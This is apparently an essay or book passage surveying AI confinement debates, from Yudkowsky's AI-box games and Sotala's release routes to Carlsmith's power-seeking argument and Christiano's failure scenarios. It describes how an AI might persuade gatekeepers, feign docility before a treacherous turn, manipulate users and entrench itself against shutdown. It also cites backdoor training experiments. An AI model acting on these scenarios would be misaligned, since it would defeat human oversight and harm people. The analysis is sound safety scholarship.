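Much of the early debate was about whether a superintelligence that could only type messages could persuade a determined gatekeeper to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky turned the question into a game. His page about it begins with a doubter who proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. A second speaker replies that a mind far better than a human one would convince them, because "humans are not secure". The doubter can't imagine what the AI could tell him to change his mind, since he can always say no. The second speaker then offers to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the doubter $10 if he holds out.

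Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. He agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they refused to release him, while the gatekeepers had no money at stake. Both released him. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, that McFadzean's game took about four hours. The gatekeeper has to listen for only two hours, but the AI's player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing.

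Hardly anyone else knows how Yudkowsky won, because the players agreed to reveal only the result. His reason was that people who read what had happened would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He has since said only that there was no clever trick. The secrecy avoids that kind of hindsight, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning argument would work outside a game. A player might, for example, release the AI to make the public take the danger more seriously, a reason a real guard wouldn't have.

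After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote out rules for future ones. They describe an unusually good gatekeeper. He knows the AI project intimately and understands the theory of superintelligence at least as well as the person playing him. He alone has the authority to release the AI. He has to stay and talk, but he may resist however he likes, including by using bad logic, flatly refusing or dropping out of character. The AI's player may not bribe or threaten the real person playing the gatekeeper, and doesn't win by tricking him into typing the wrong words.

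In other ways the rules favor the AI. The gatekeeper can't consult a committee or a friend. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say the AI has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that he tested it and the patients died. If he wants a week to think, the AI's player can declare that the week has passed. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI's player decides what he finds. Real developers could run tests whose results the AI didn't get to decide.

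The rules also exclude careless security. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but he treated that as a separate question. The rules exclude useful gifts too. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device, or grants a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the AI's player still hasn't won. The standard game counts only a knowing release by an informed person. Yet such gifts are how an AI would gain resources from people who wanted the device and did not intend to release the AI. Yudkowsky's ideas for later tests included a version with a "Trojan Horse gift" and an outside judge to recognise one.

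Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He didn't explain why, but there had been only two games, with no rules agreed beforehand except the secrecy and the minimum time. He also chose his opponents. His policy was to play only people who wanted to box a superintelligence and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. Such people are the right ones to prove wrong, but they may be unusually overconfident, and a laboratory wouldn't necessarily hire them as guards.

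The gatekeepers had called themselves firmly committed. On the mailing list, Hal Finney asked how committed they had really been and what they had imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that future gatekeepers answer such questions in public before the game, so that others could judge how much it took to change their minds. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to propose it next time.

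People later began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He suspected that they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it. He played three more games after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. The gatekeeper who lost later wrote that he had tried not to care about the money and had mostly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

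Yudkowsky won three of the five games. They were not a random sample of such games, but if they had been, a standard 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The experiment does show that a person can sometimes talk a confident opponent out of a position the opponent thought unshakeable, which undermines the claim that one can always just say no. It is very weak evidence of how often trained guards would give in if they believed that lives depended on them.

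Higher stakes could weaken the guard's resolve as well as strengthen it. A real guard with a sick relative at home might be offered a real cure for cancer, which in the game is only a line of text.

A real AI would also have much longer than four hours. If a gatekeeper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in each day, independent of other days, the chance of getting through 1,000 days without a release is about 37%. If three gatekeepers had to agree, and each gave in independently, the chance of a release on any given day would fall to one in a billion. But they would be talking to the same AI, and an argument that persuaded one would probably be more likely than most to persuade the others.

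### What early researchers concluded about confinement

The academic work gave more support to boxes than the game did. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world, where people could study it before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. He concluded that a perfect seal was impossible, or at least pointless, because a useful AI has to affect people somehow and even watching it lets information out. Letting information in is also risky, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how to get its observers to release it. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier, weaker systems, which people had a better chance of containing.

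In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom studied the related idea of an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. They found most of the proposed controls discouraging. Physical barriers were always worth having but not enough, and shaping the AI's motives looked promising but required a better understanding of those motives than anyone had. They still thought an oracle was safer than an AI that could act freely, and they expected more research to help because few people had worked on the problem.

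Sotala summarized this literature in much the same way. Writers were reluctant to promise that people could hold a much smarter mind against its will, but a careful design might work if it combined several outside safeguards with an AI that had some motivation to stay confined. Someone who read this work in 2012 would have learned that confinement was unreliable but that developers should still use it.

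Early writers on AI takeover wrote mostly about whether confining an AI could work, and much less about whether anyone would try. Chalmers was a partial exception. He warned that commercial, intellectual or military competition might lead people to ignore safety constraints, but then largely set that practical problem aside. He also noted that people would presumably keep some way to give the AI more access to the world, and that they might have to use it to get many of the AI's benefits.

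One participant in a later online discussion defended the others' silence. This person wrote that everyone doing useful work on oracles knew that letting several organisations keep one for long would end in disaster, and hoped that a single careful group could use the first oracle quickly enough to make the world safe. They hadn't written this down, the participant said, because it would have sounded like a request to let them run the universe. That may be true, but readers of the papers could hardly have guessed it. The plan also assumes even more caution than the takeover stories do, because it depends on one careful group having the only oracle.

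### Who thought people would be careful?

According to Sotala, the standard scenario assumed that an AI's creators would be cautious, and he thought this assumption had led people to study confinement. He suggested that the creators might instead free the AI or even put it in charge of a company.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that it was sceptics who used to bring up the box. The sceptics thought that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that its builders would surely keep it behind suspicious, highly trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that premise when they replied. They call the idea "quaint" now that companies routinely connect their AIs to the internet.

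The older texts give them a good deal of support. In the 2002 dialogue, the person who wants sealed hardware is the one who doubts there is a problem. Davis, who thought Bostrom's fears exaggerated, recommended off switches and simple software for the power grid. Sotala's own 2016 post introduces confinement as a common argument against worrying about AI. In Yudkowsky's one-week story, the AI starts with a network connection that nobody seems to have hesitated to give it.

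But the takeover writers did make some of these assumptions. Bostrom treated confinement as optional, since his AI escapes from an isolated computer only if its makers have put it in one. He did assume that its makers would be alert, because the AI's long pretence of docility would be wasted effort if they weren't paying attention or wouldn't react to what they saw. So the assumption of confinement came from the sceptics, while the takeover writers assumed watchful developers who could switch the AI off. Sotala is right that caution was part of the standard story, though it is unfair to suggest that the takeover writers all expected people to lock the AI up.

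Yudkowsky and Soares's memory of their own answer is less reliable. According to If Anyone Builds It, they used to reply that anyone could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen meters of concrete and never going near them, but that such an AI would be "safe, but useless". They add that people often mistake this for the claim that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. Yet Yudkowsky did claim that in 2002. He doesn't mention usefulness on the page, and he designed the experiment to demonstrate manipulation. The argument from usefulness was around by 2010, when Chalmers published a version of it, which roughly fits their date of "fifteen years ago". But readers who thought the debate was about persuasion had learned that from Yudkowsky's experiment, its most famous example.

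It made sense to argue on the sceptics' terms, because an AI that could escape from careful people could presumably do at least as well among careless ones. A writer who showed that an AI could escape its box would have covered the easier case too. This argument supports the claim that a takeover is possible, but it is misleading as a description of how one would happen, because it draws attention to the measures for confining the AI. If customers were going to give the AI their passwords, a laboratory that prepared for an escape would have prepared for the wrong event.

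### Did the argument discourage confinement?

In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins, which connected it to outside websites and services. Some people in the AI safety community thought their own side was partly to blame. One of them told the history as a joke. In the joke, Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill everyone, technology optimists propose to put it in a box, and he explains persuasively why that won't work. Twenty years later the optimists agree that it won't work and don't bother, and the safety people are shocked. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky had been right about the box, but complained that nobody had asked companies to use one anyway. If someone had, OpenAI might have waited another year or two before connecting its models to the internet, or never done it, though the commenter admitted that we can't know.

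Another participant had proposed training an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, keeping it in an isolated system, and selling the games and artworks it made there after checking them for hidden dangers. Safety researchers could have studied the AI in the meantime. The people he consulted told him that the plan would fail against an extremely superhuman AI and so was not very useful. Some months later, after seeing what companies were doing, they found it more reasonable. A third participant objected to the habit of calling every imperfect precaution worthless, because a system that isn't fully secure might still slow an AI down or give people a warning.

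Yudkowsky and Soares's main defence is that confinement was never a serious option for anyone who wanted to use the AI. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, through whom people hope to get miraculous new technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, since otherwise humans could have invented the technology themselves. The AI can therefore act in the world through her without persuading her to release it. Constraining the AI tightly enough to prevent this would also prevent people from getting anything useful from it.

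This argument is better than the one about persuasion because it doesn't depend on how strong-willed Alice is. It also explains why companies that had never heard of Yudkowsky would give an AI access to the world. An AI makes more money if it can read a customer's email and search the web, and a company that withheld this access would lose business to its competitors.

But the argument leaves out the many arrangements between a concrete bunker and an open internet connection, some of which are useful. A program that checks mathematical proofs can be short and thoroughly understood. If an AI may submit proofs only to that program, and nothing leaves the machine except the checker's verdict, mathematicians can learn which of their conjectures are true while the AI has hardly any influence on anyone. Alice's problem is that she can't check what she is building. When people can easily check the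 result, a narrow channel gives up much less of the benefit, though this is little help to a company that wants to sell a general assistant.

The early researchers were also less united than the charge implies. In one discussion of the AI-box game, a researcher wrote that he still supported some kind of confinement, as did nearly everyone he had talked to about it at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. He expected it to work best on systems only modestly smarter than humans, but thought it required few enough resources to be worth having more widely. He thought the game was fun and provided a little evidence, but didn't show that confinement was useless. Chalmers and Armstrong's group had already published similar conclusions.

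The wider public mostly heard the short version, that you can't box something smarter than you. That slogan may well have discouraged a few people from working on boxes, as the man with the games and artworks found when he asked for advice. It is much less likely to have changed OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT. A company that took the slogan seriously would have had a reason not to build such an AI at all, while any other company had paying customers who wanted the plugins.

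## Why might people give an AI resources freely?

In 2016, Sotala used the term "voluntary release" for people choosing to free or empower an AI. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 were a small example. Sotala pointed out that if one careful group successfully confines its AI, this may not help much once another group builds a similar one and sets it free.

A single careless group could be enough to leave a dangerous AI unconfined. As an invented example, if 20 organisations can each build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping its own confined, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

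In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) predicted that the owners of an oracle AI would be tempted to let it act on its own, because it could then do much more for them. In a 2016 post, Sotala gave four reasons people might release an AI: profit and competition, ethical concerns, confidence in its safety, and desperation. In 2018 he added crime and terrorism.

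### Profit and competition

Companies have the most resources to give an AI. Sotala pointed out that businesses have always automated whatever they could, both to save money and because machines do some jobs better. A capable enough AI might run a whole business better than people do, since it would think faster, take in more information and waste no effort on office politics. To do so, it would need the power to spend, hire and sign contracts, so owners who want the benefit would have to give it that power. In the most extreme version, which Sotala described in 2018, an AI's creators put it in charge of a major corporation and let it use the corporation's resources as it likes.

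Competition can push even cautious owners to give an AI resources freely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rival firms earn 10 each if both make a human approve every decision their AI takes. If only one drops the approvals, it earns 15 and its slower rival earns 4. If both drop them, they earn 8 each. A firm without approvals also expects to lose 2 from accidents. Dropping the approvals then yields 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps them, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival drops them too. Both firms therefore drop them and earn 6 each instead of 10, ending up worse off, as both sides do in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. If accidents cost a firm 6 instead of 2, it would earn more by keeping the approvals, whatever its rival did. Liability law or a regulator could therefore reverse the outcome without any change in the technology.

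The pressure to give AI systems control is greatest where speed decides who wins. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of trading programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Armed forces face a similar problem. The US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a person has to order each possibly lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person only supervises and can step in. With some missile defences, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to spread through any broad field where the stakes are high and people have to act quickly against opponents.

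That claim is narrower than it may sound, because most organisations wouldn't lose much if a manager took an afternoon to approve something. Organisations also can't automate a job that the machine can't do, even if they want to. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that in 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In 2015, almost all of those vehicles still had crews.

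Fear of a costly malfunction could also stop a company. Sotala accepted that this might hold back large, established firms, but he thought their caution would encourage start-ups, which could use riskier AIs to overtake them. A hypothetical example supports his view. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets can earn $2 million by deploying an AI that has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only about $50,000 and it goes ahead. A firm with $2 billion in assets would have to pay for any damage in full, so it would face the whole $10 million expected loss and refuse.

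Founders might give an AI control of a whole company, not only a budget. On one reading of US company law, a person can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI decides, and then withdraw, leaving no human in charge. Someone could set up several AIs this way and risk only the starting money they gave each one.

### The Knight Capital example

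Sotala cited Knight Capital as evidence that companies will accept such risks. The American trading firm lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market missed one of them. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped this function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. On 1 August 2012, new orders arrived carrying a signal that had once been used to switch the function on. The function started again, and the server kept sending orders after the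 customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion of shares sold by mistake.

Knight had no automatic control that could stop this. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, and nobody acted on them. A rule adopted in 2010 already required firms like Knight to have proper controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first time it had enforced the rule, and Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in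 $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the loss, nearly forty times as large as the penalty, pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

Knight Capital had every reason to protect its own money, yet it gave a program enough access to the market to ruin the company in less than an hour, and didn't install a working safeguard. This is good evidence that self-interest and a written rule don't guarantee caution. It is weaker evidence for Sotala's inference that companies will knowingly accept a large risk if the possible profit is large enough, because Knight's managers didn't know the old code was there and so hadn't weighed the risk.

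The program also differed from the kind of AI Sotala had in mind, because it had no goals of its own and did nothing to stop people from switching it off. Knight's staff could see the losses within minutes, whereas an AI that quietly collected resources for itself might be profitable the whole time.

### Crime, conscience, confidence and desperation

Criminals might give an AI stolen card numbers, rented servers and the bank accounts of front companies, partly to distance themselves from the crime. The threat of prison hasn't stopped them so far, so the remaining defence is to keep the most capable AIs away from them. Most criminals want to live to enjoy the money, which gives them a reason to keep control of the AI, but a cult that hoped for the end of the world would have no such reason. Few such cults exist and they are rarely rich, although Yudkowsky's week-long scenario wouldn't need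 a rich one.

Other people might free an AI because they thought it wrong to confine it. Sotala cited the philosopher David Gunkel, who has asked whether machines could have moral rights. Sotala added that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child and want it to be free, even while knowing that nothing in it corresponds to an ability to suffer. Such a designer can give the AI a way out but usually not much money. If releasing the AI required more than one person, colleagues could stop it. It would also help if people who wanted to treat an AI well did so without giving it power, such as a connection to a bank.

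A careful, well-meaning developer would most likely give an AI resources out of confidence that it is safe. Sotala distinguished developers who think the AI is too weak to be dangerous from those who think they have given it human values. Both then give it whatever a useful program normally gets, such as internet access and customers' data. They may be right, in which case the release does no harm. Only evidence that the AI is dangerous would stop them, and a misaligned AI that is waiting for its chance will try not to provide any.

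Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested developing cheap, ready-made confinement software, so that even a team that didn't expect to build anything dangerous would have some protection. But they worried that a team might run a few basic procedures and feel it had done its duty.

The economist James Miller argues that a person who is close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might be desperate enough to free even an AI they believed to be dangerous. Suppose a dying ruler has a 1% chance of surviving without help, and thinks a freed AI would have a 10% chance of saving him and a 50% chance of killing everybody. If he cares only about his own life, he will free it. His guards and engineers, who expect to live for decades, would have reason to refuse. Requiring several people to agree before an AI is freed is therefore a good defence against one desperate person, but a worse one against a government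 that is losing a war, because everyone who must agree may be desperate too.

### The adviser nobody dares to contradict

An AI could also gain control without leaving its box. Sotala gives the example of a corporation whose AI officially only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. By following it, the managers give the AI their authority and, with it, the use of everything the corporation owns.

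Sotala and Yampolskiy took the idea from a 1992 discussion of APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors. As doctors came to trust the system, they might start to act on its recommendations automatically, and those who disagreed would find it increasingly hard to say so. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made a related point about bureaucrats, who often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result. Obeying an AI would be an even better way to avoid blame. Sotala also mentioned robots that find snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust the robot completely, they are in effect carrying out its orders, so giving the robot a gun would barely change who decides whom to shoot.

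Fear of blame can lead people to follow an AI's advice even when they strongly doubt it. Suppose an employee who follows bad advice loses 5, because everyone else would have followed it too, while one who rejects good advice is fired and loses 100. (These numbers are also invented.) If *p* is the chance that the advice is bad, the employee does better by rejecting it only when 5*p* > 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 95%. An employee who was 90% sure that the AI was wrong would therefore still follow its advice.

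Sotala took this idea furthest in an imagined scenario about Google. The company lets a strategic adviser AI guide its product launches, which makes it more powerful. It then follows the AI into increasingly questionable actions, and soon nobody is strong enough to stop Google. The AI writes hard-to-understand code that secretly sabotages everyone else's AI projects, until Google is the world's dominant power.

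The scenario depends on a very long run of good advice. Real advisers make mistakes, and each mistake reminds people to check. The APACHE passage was also a warning about what might happen, not a report of what doctors had done. An employer concerned about this could plant some bad advice and reward the employees who rejected it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe testing the AI itself in a similar way, by mixing questions with known answers in with the real ones.

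### Why blocking one route is not enough

Sotala called the routes to freedom disjunctive, meaning that any one of them would be enough. Critics had complained that AI takeover stories require every event in a long series to happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the disaster needs several conditions at once, so it can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

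Suppose someone has built a dangerous AI that has a 30% chance of escaping, a 40% chance of being released by people, and a 20% chance of gaining control as an adviser. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 66%. If engineers then invented a perfect box, the chance of escape would fall to zero, but the total would fall only to 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 52%.

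The routes are probably not independent, because carelessness makes all of them more likely. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In the careless world, the chances of escape, release and control by advice are 50%, 70% and 35%. In the careful world, they are 10%, 10% and 5%. Each route's average chance is the same as before, but the totals change.

| How the routes are related (invented numbers) | Chance of at least one | The same with escape blocked |
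|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66% | 52% |
| More likely together, in a careless world | 57% | 48% |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 40% | 40% |
| Never occurring together | 90% | 60% |

When the routes tend to occur together, the total risk is lower, but the perfect box also helps less, because somebody would often release the AI that the box kept from escaping. Improving the general level of caution would reduce the risk far more. If everyone lived in the careful world, the total risk would be about 23%, even with an ordinary box.

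The calculation also assumes that a better box doesn't change how people behave. If a safe box made people more relaxed, or made the AI so much less useful that its owners were more tempted to let it out, the chance of release might rise from 40% to 55%. The total would then be 64%, so the perfect box would have barely reduced it.

In an online discussion of Sotala's series, a sceptical reader objected that he had left out many other things that would have to happen. This is partly right. Sotala's list covers only the ways an AI could become free to act, but the AI would also have to be misaligned and able to do great damage. If those two conditions together had a 6% chance of holding, the 66% in the example would become a 4.0% chance of disaster, and the 52% would become 3.1%. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala's 2018 book chapter, partly answers the objection by listing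 alternative ways to meet other conditions too, such as different ways for an AI to become dangerously capable. But every condition would still have to be met, and the scenario would fail if even one of them had no good alternatives.

### Deploying an AI that nobody can vouch for

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most thorough account of why people might hand power to a dangerous AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

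| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
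| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith didn't think the figure was precise, and it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried lower and higher inputs. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises seem much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, and setting both to 100% while leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%.

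By the time Carlsmith wrote, escape had become a side issue. He allowed that an AI might break out of a laboratory, but in his main argument people put it to work themselves. He took seriously the objection that people wouldn't use a dangerous AI. If nobody could build planes that stayed in the air, we wouldn't expect many plane crashes, because people wouldn't fly. If household robots kept killing cats, nobody would buy one. He concluded that people won't deploy an AI that is plainly unsafe, and that the danger comes from AIs that are very useful and behave well in every test people think to run.

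He compared them to a new breed of chimpanzee, cleverer than humans, which scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and make people a billion dollars. They don't care about humans, and would take power if that got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, there would be enormous pressure to ask them for a vaccine during a pandemic. People who refused to consult them would lose elections and business to people who did. As more people relied on them, the chimpanzees would have better opportunities to seize power than they had in the laboratory.

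The deployers Carlsmith describes can also make reasonable mistakes about the danger. If ten companies with similar AIs each make an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger, the company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to deploy. Its estimate is probably too low, for the same reason that auction winners often pay too much. Companies also get some of the benefits even if the AI is misaligned, because it may earn them money for years before it does anything wrong.

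Deployment would also give a misaligned AI more influence, which gives it another reason to pretend to be harmless, as Bostrom described. It could even appeal to people's concern for its welfare, whether or not it deserved that concern. This complicates the contrast between taking and receiving. If people give an AI access because it has pretended to be harmless, they do so voluntarily, but the early writers were right that the AI would get it by deceit.

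### Liability, small grants and second thoughts

Deployers do have a lot to lose. Carlsmith noted that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies race each other to market, yet we don't see them abandon safety, possibly because customers, regulators and courts have set a high enough minimum. The argument that competition will erode safety can sound convincing for almost any industry, but whether it does depends on the details of that industry.

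The comparison is least reassuring when the harm falls on other people. Boeing's customers knew which company's planes had crashed. Carlsmith compared deploying AI to climate change, in which each emitter gets the full benefit of its emissions but bears very little of the harm. Each decision to deploy an AI may add only a small risk, but together these risks could become large. Liability also offers little protection against a disaster so large that no courts remain to enforce it.

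Another defence is to give an AI only a little at a time. Carlsmith described hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. This is normally safe, because the employer pays Bob for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and can rely on the law if he steals. Many deployers would set such limits to protect themselves, as Knight should have done. An AI that expects to be given more later also has something to lose by misbehaving. But Carlsmith added that the arrangement depends on Bob's abilities, because a good enough hacker could get into the account without being given the password.

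People can also change their minds about a technology. Carlsmith pointed out that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and that we have mostly refrained from cloning humans although it might have been profitable. A few frightening incidents with AI could lead to recalls, new laws or even bans. Sotala thought regulation might work if many companies began to let AIs run their daily business, but he said the right rules would depend on details nobody could yet foresee.

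Small grants offer less protection when many people make them to the same AI. If 10 million customers each allow a copy of it to spend up to $200, the copies can together spend $2 billion. Each customer takes a modest risk and can cancel at any time, but none can see what all the copies are doing. The company that runs the AI is better placed to notice and could cut off every copy at once, but it would have to give up the income from 10 million customers, perhaps based only on a suspicion.

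## Could people lose control without anything being stolen?

In April 2000, the same year Yudkowsky founded his institute, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) quoted a long passage about how machines might come to control people. Its author thought humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had to accept whatever they decided. He denied that people would "voluntarily turn power over to the machines" or that the machines would "willfully seize power".

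The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski argued that as society grew more complicated and machines grew cleverer, people would let machines make more of the decisions because the results would be better. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for humans to make sensibly. The machines would then be in effective control, and "turning them off would amount to suicide".

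Kaczynski's denial that people would hand over power is a little misleading, because his story consists of small handovers. People choose to let a machine route the trains or set the price of bread, and each choice may be right, but nobody chooses to give up as much control as these choices add up to.

In an invented example, a power company has 100 operators who can run the grid by hand, and it needs at least 30 to do so. It installs an AI that does the job better, stops training new operators, and loses a fifth of those remaining each year. After five years it has 33 left and could still return to manual control, but after six it has 26 and can't, even though nobody made an important decision in the sixth year. The company could avoid this by paying 30 operators to stay in practice, which would cost far less than keeping 100 but would still mean spending money on skills it hopes never to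 use.

People could lose control by giving things away in three ways. Drift of this kind leads to *dependence*, in which no AI seeks power but people keep the machines running because they can't manage without them. In *betrayal*, an AI behaves well, people trust it with more and more, and it makes Bostrom's treacherous turn once it has enough power. In *entrenchment*, many AI systems gradually come to run companies, government offices and armies, and together can stop anyone who tries to remove them. Real events could mix all three, but the defences differ. For example, a test that exposed every AI with hidden goals would prevent betrayal but not dependence.

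### Earning trust before a betrayal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how betrayal could arise from the way companies train AI today. A company first trains a model on a large amount of data, then adjusts it to behave in ways human reviewers rate highly. Suppose the model has picked up a long-range goal nobody intended, and can tell that it is in training. It then has two reasons to behave well. High ratings make its supervisors more likely to trust it and run many copies of it. They also protect the goal, because training strengthens whatever leads to high ratings and would weaken the goal if it led to low ones. After release these reasons fade, and the model can seek power more directly.

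Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well during training and badly when the date suggested they were in use. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove hidden bad behaviour, but not that ordinary training would produce it, since the researchers had trained it in on purpose.

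They also sketched two threat models. In "assisted decision-making", people use AIs as personal assistants. The assistants manipulate their users emotionally, give them slanted information, and receive responsibility for increasingly important tasks, including designing better AIs, until they effectively control large corporations. In "weapons development", AIs invent weapons more powerful than any humans have, get into a factory by hacking or persuasion, and use the weapons to attack or extort people.

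According to Ngo and colleagues, the weapons story is closer than the assistant story to Yudkowsky's early scenario, because in it a few AIs quickly invent something overwhelming. They wrote that many other researchers worry more about millions or billions of copies of AI assistants. As early signs, they mentioned that many users have romantic feelings for chatbots and that an AI built to find drugs had also designed toxins. Neither example involves an AI with a plan. People repurposed the drug program, and a person who loves a chatbot doesn't usually give it authority to sign contracts.

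### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, described the best-known slow version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He outlined two failures, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang", and wrote that the familiar picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works only on things people can measure quickly. An AI can find out what makes Bob vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because people can't quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expected AI to make people far better at the measurable kind of task while progress on the other kind lagged.

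Institutions would then increasingly pursue what is measured instead of what the measures are meant to track. Companies would make profits, eventually in large part by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would bring down the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them. People would notice and correct some of this for a while. But the corrections would become too complicated for human reasoning, and AIs that also aim at easily measured targets would take over making them.

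Christiano doubted that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In his scenario, people really would get richer for a while, and informed people would sincerely disagree. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There would be a great deal of deceit, but nobody would have to plan it. If the target is fewer complaints, software that hides complaints can outperform software that prevents crime, even if its only goal is to reduce the number of complaints.

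In the bang scenario, some AIs also want influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well. An AI that seeks influence would perform well, because doing a good job is a way to gain more of it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but he worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is very specific. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on doing the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. If people responded by favouring systems that seemed nice, they would reward those systems whether or not they were nice.

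At first these systems would gain influence by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. A few would fail openly. For example, an automated company might run off with money. If people handled small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that scared them into doing more. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then put their position after a collapse ahead of staying on good terms with people. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might start the collapse, which would spread as each failing system disrupted others.

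Christiano also described a version with no visible disaster. Military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and order a strong response, but that order may have no effect either.

The timing is the least certain part of the bang. Many separate systems have to turn against people at about the same time, possibly without having agreed to. Christiano explains this by saying they all react to the same shock, which is more believable if they share a design than if they come from unrelated projects. He also wrote that any precise story of this kind is very unlikely to come true in detail.

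Two years later, on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people couldn't reverse such a change. He asked Filan to imagine that humanity had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would depend on the AIs because they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be entrenched because they could stop people from reversing the change.

### Bank accounts and the power to hire

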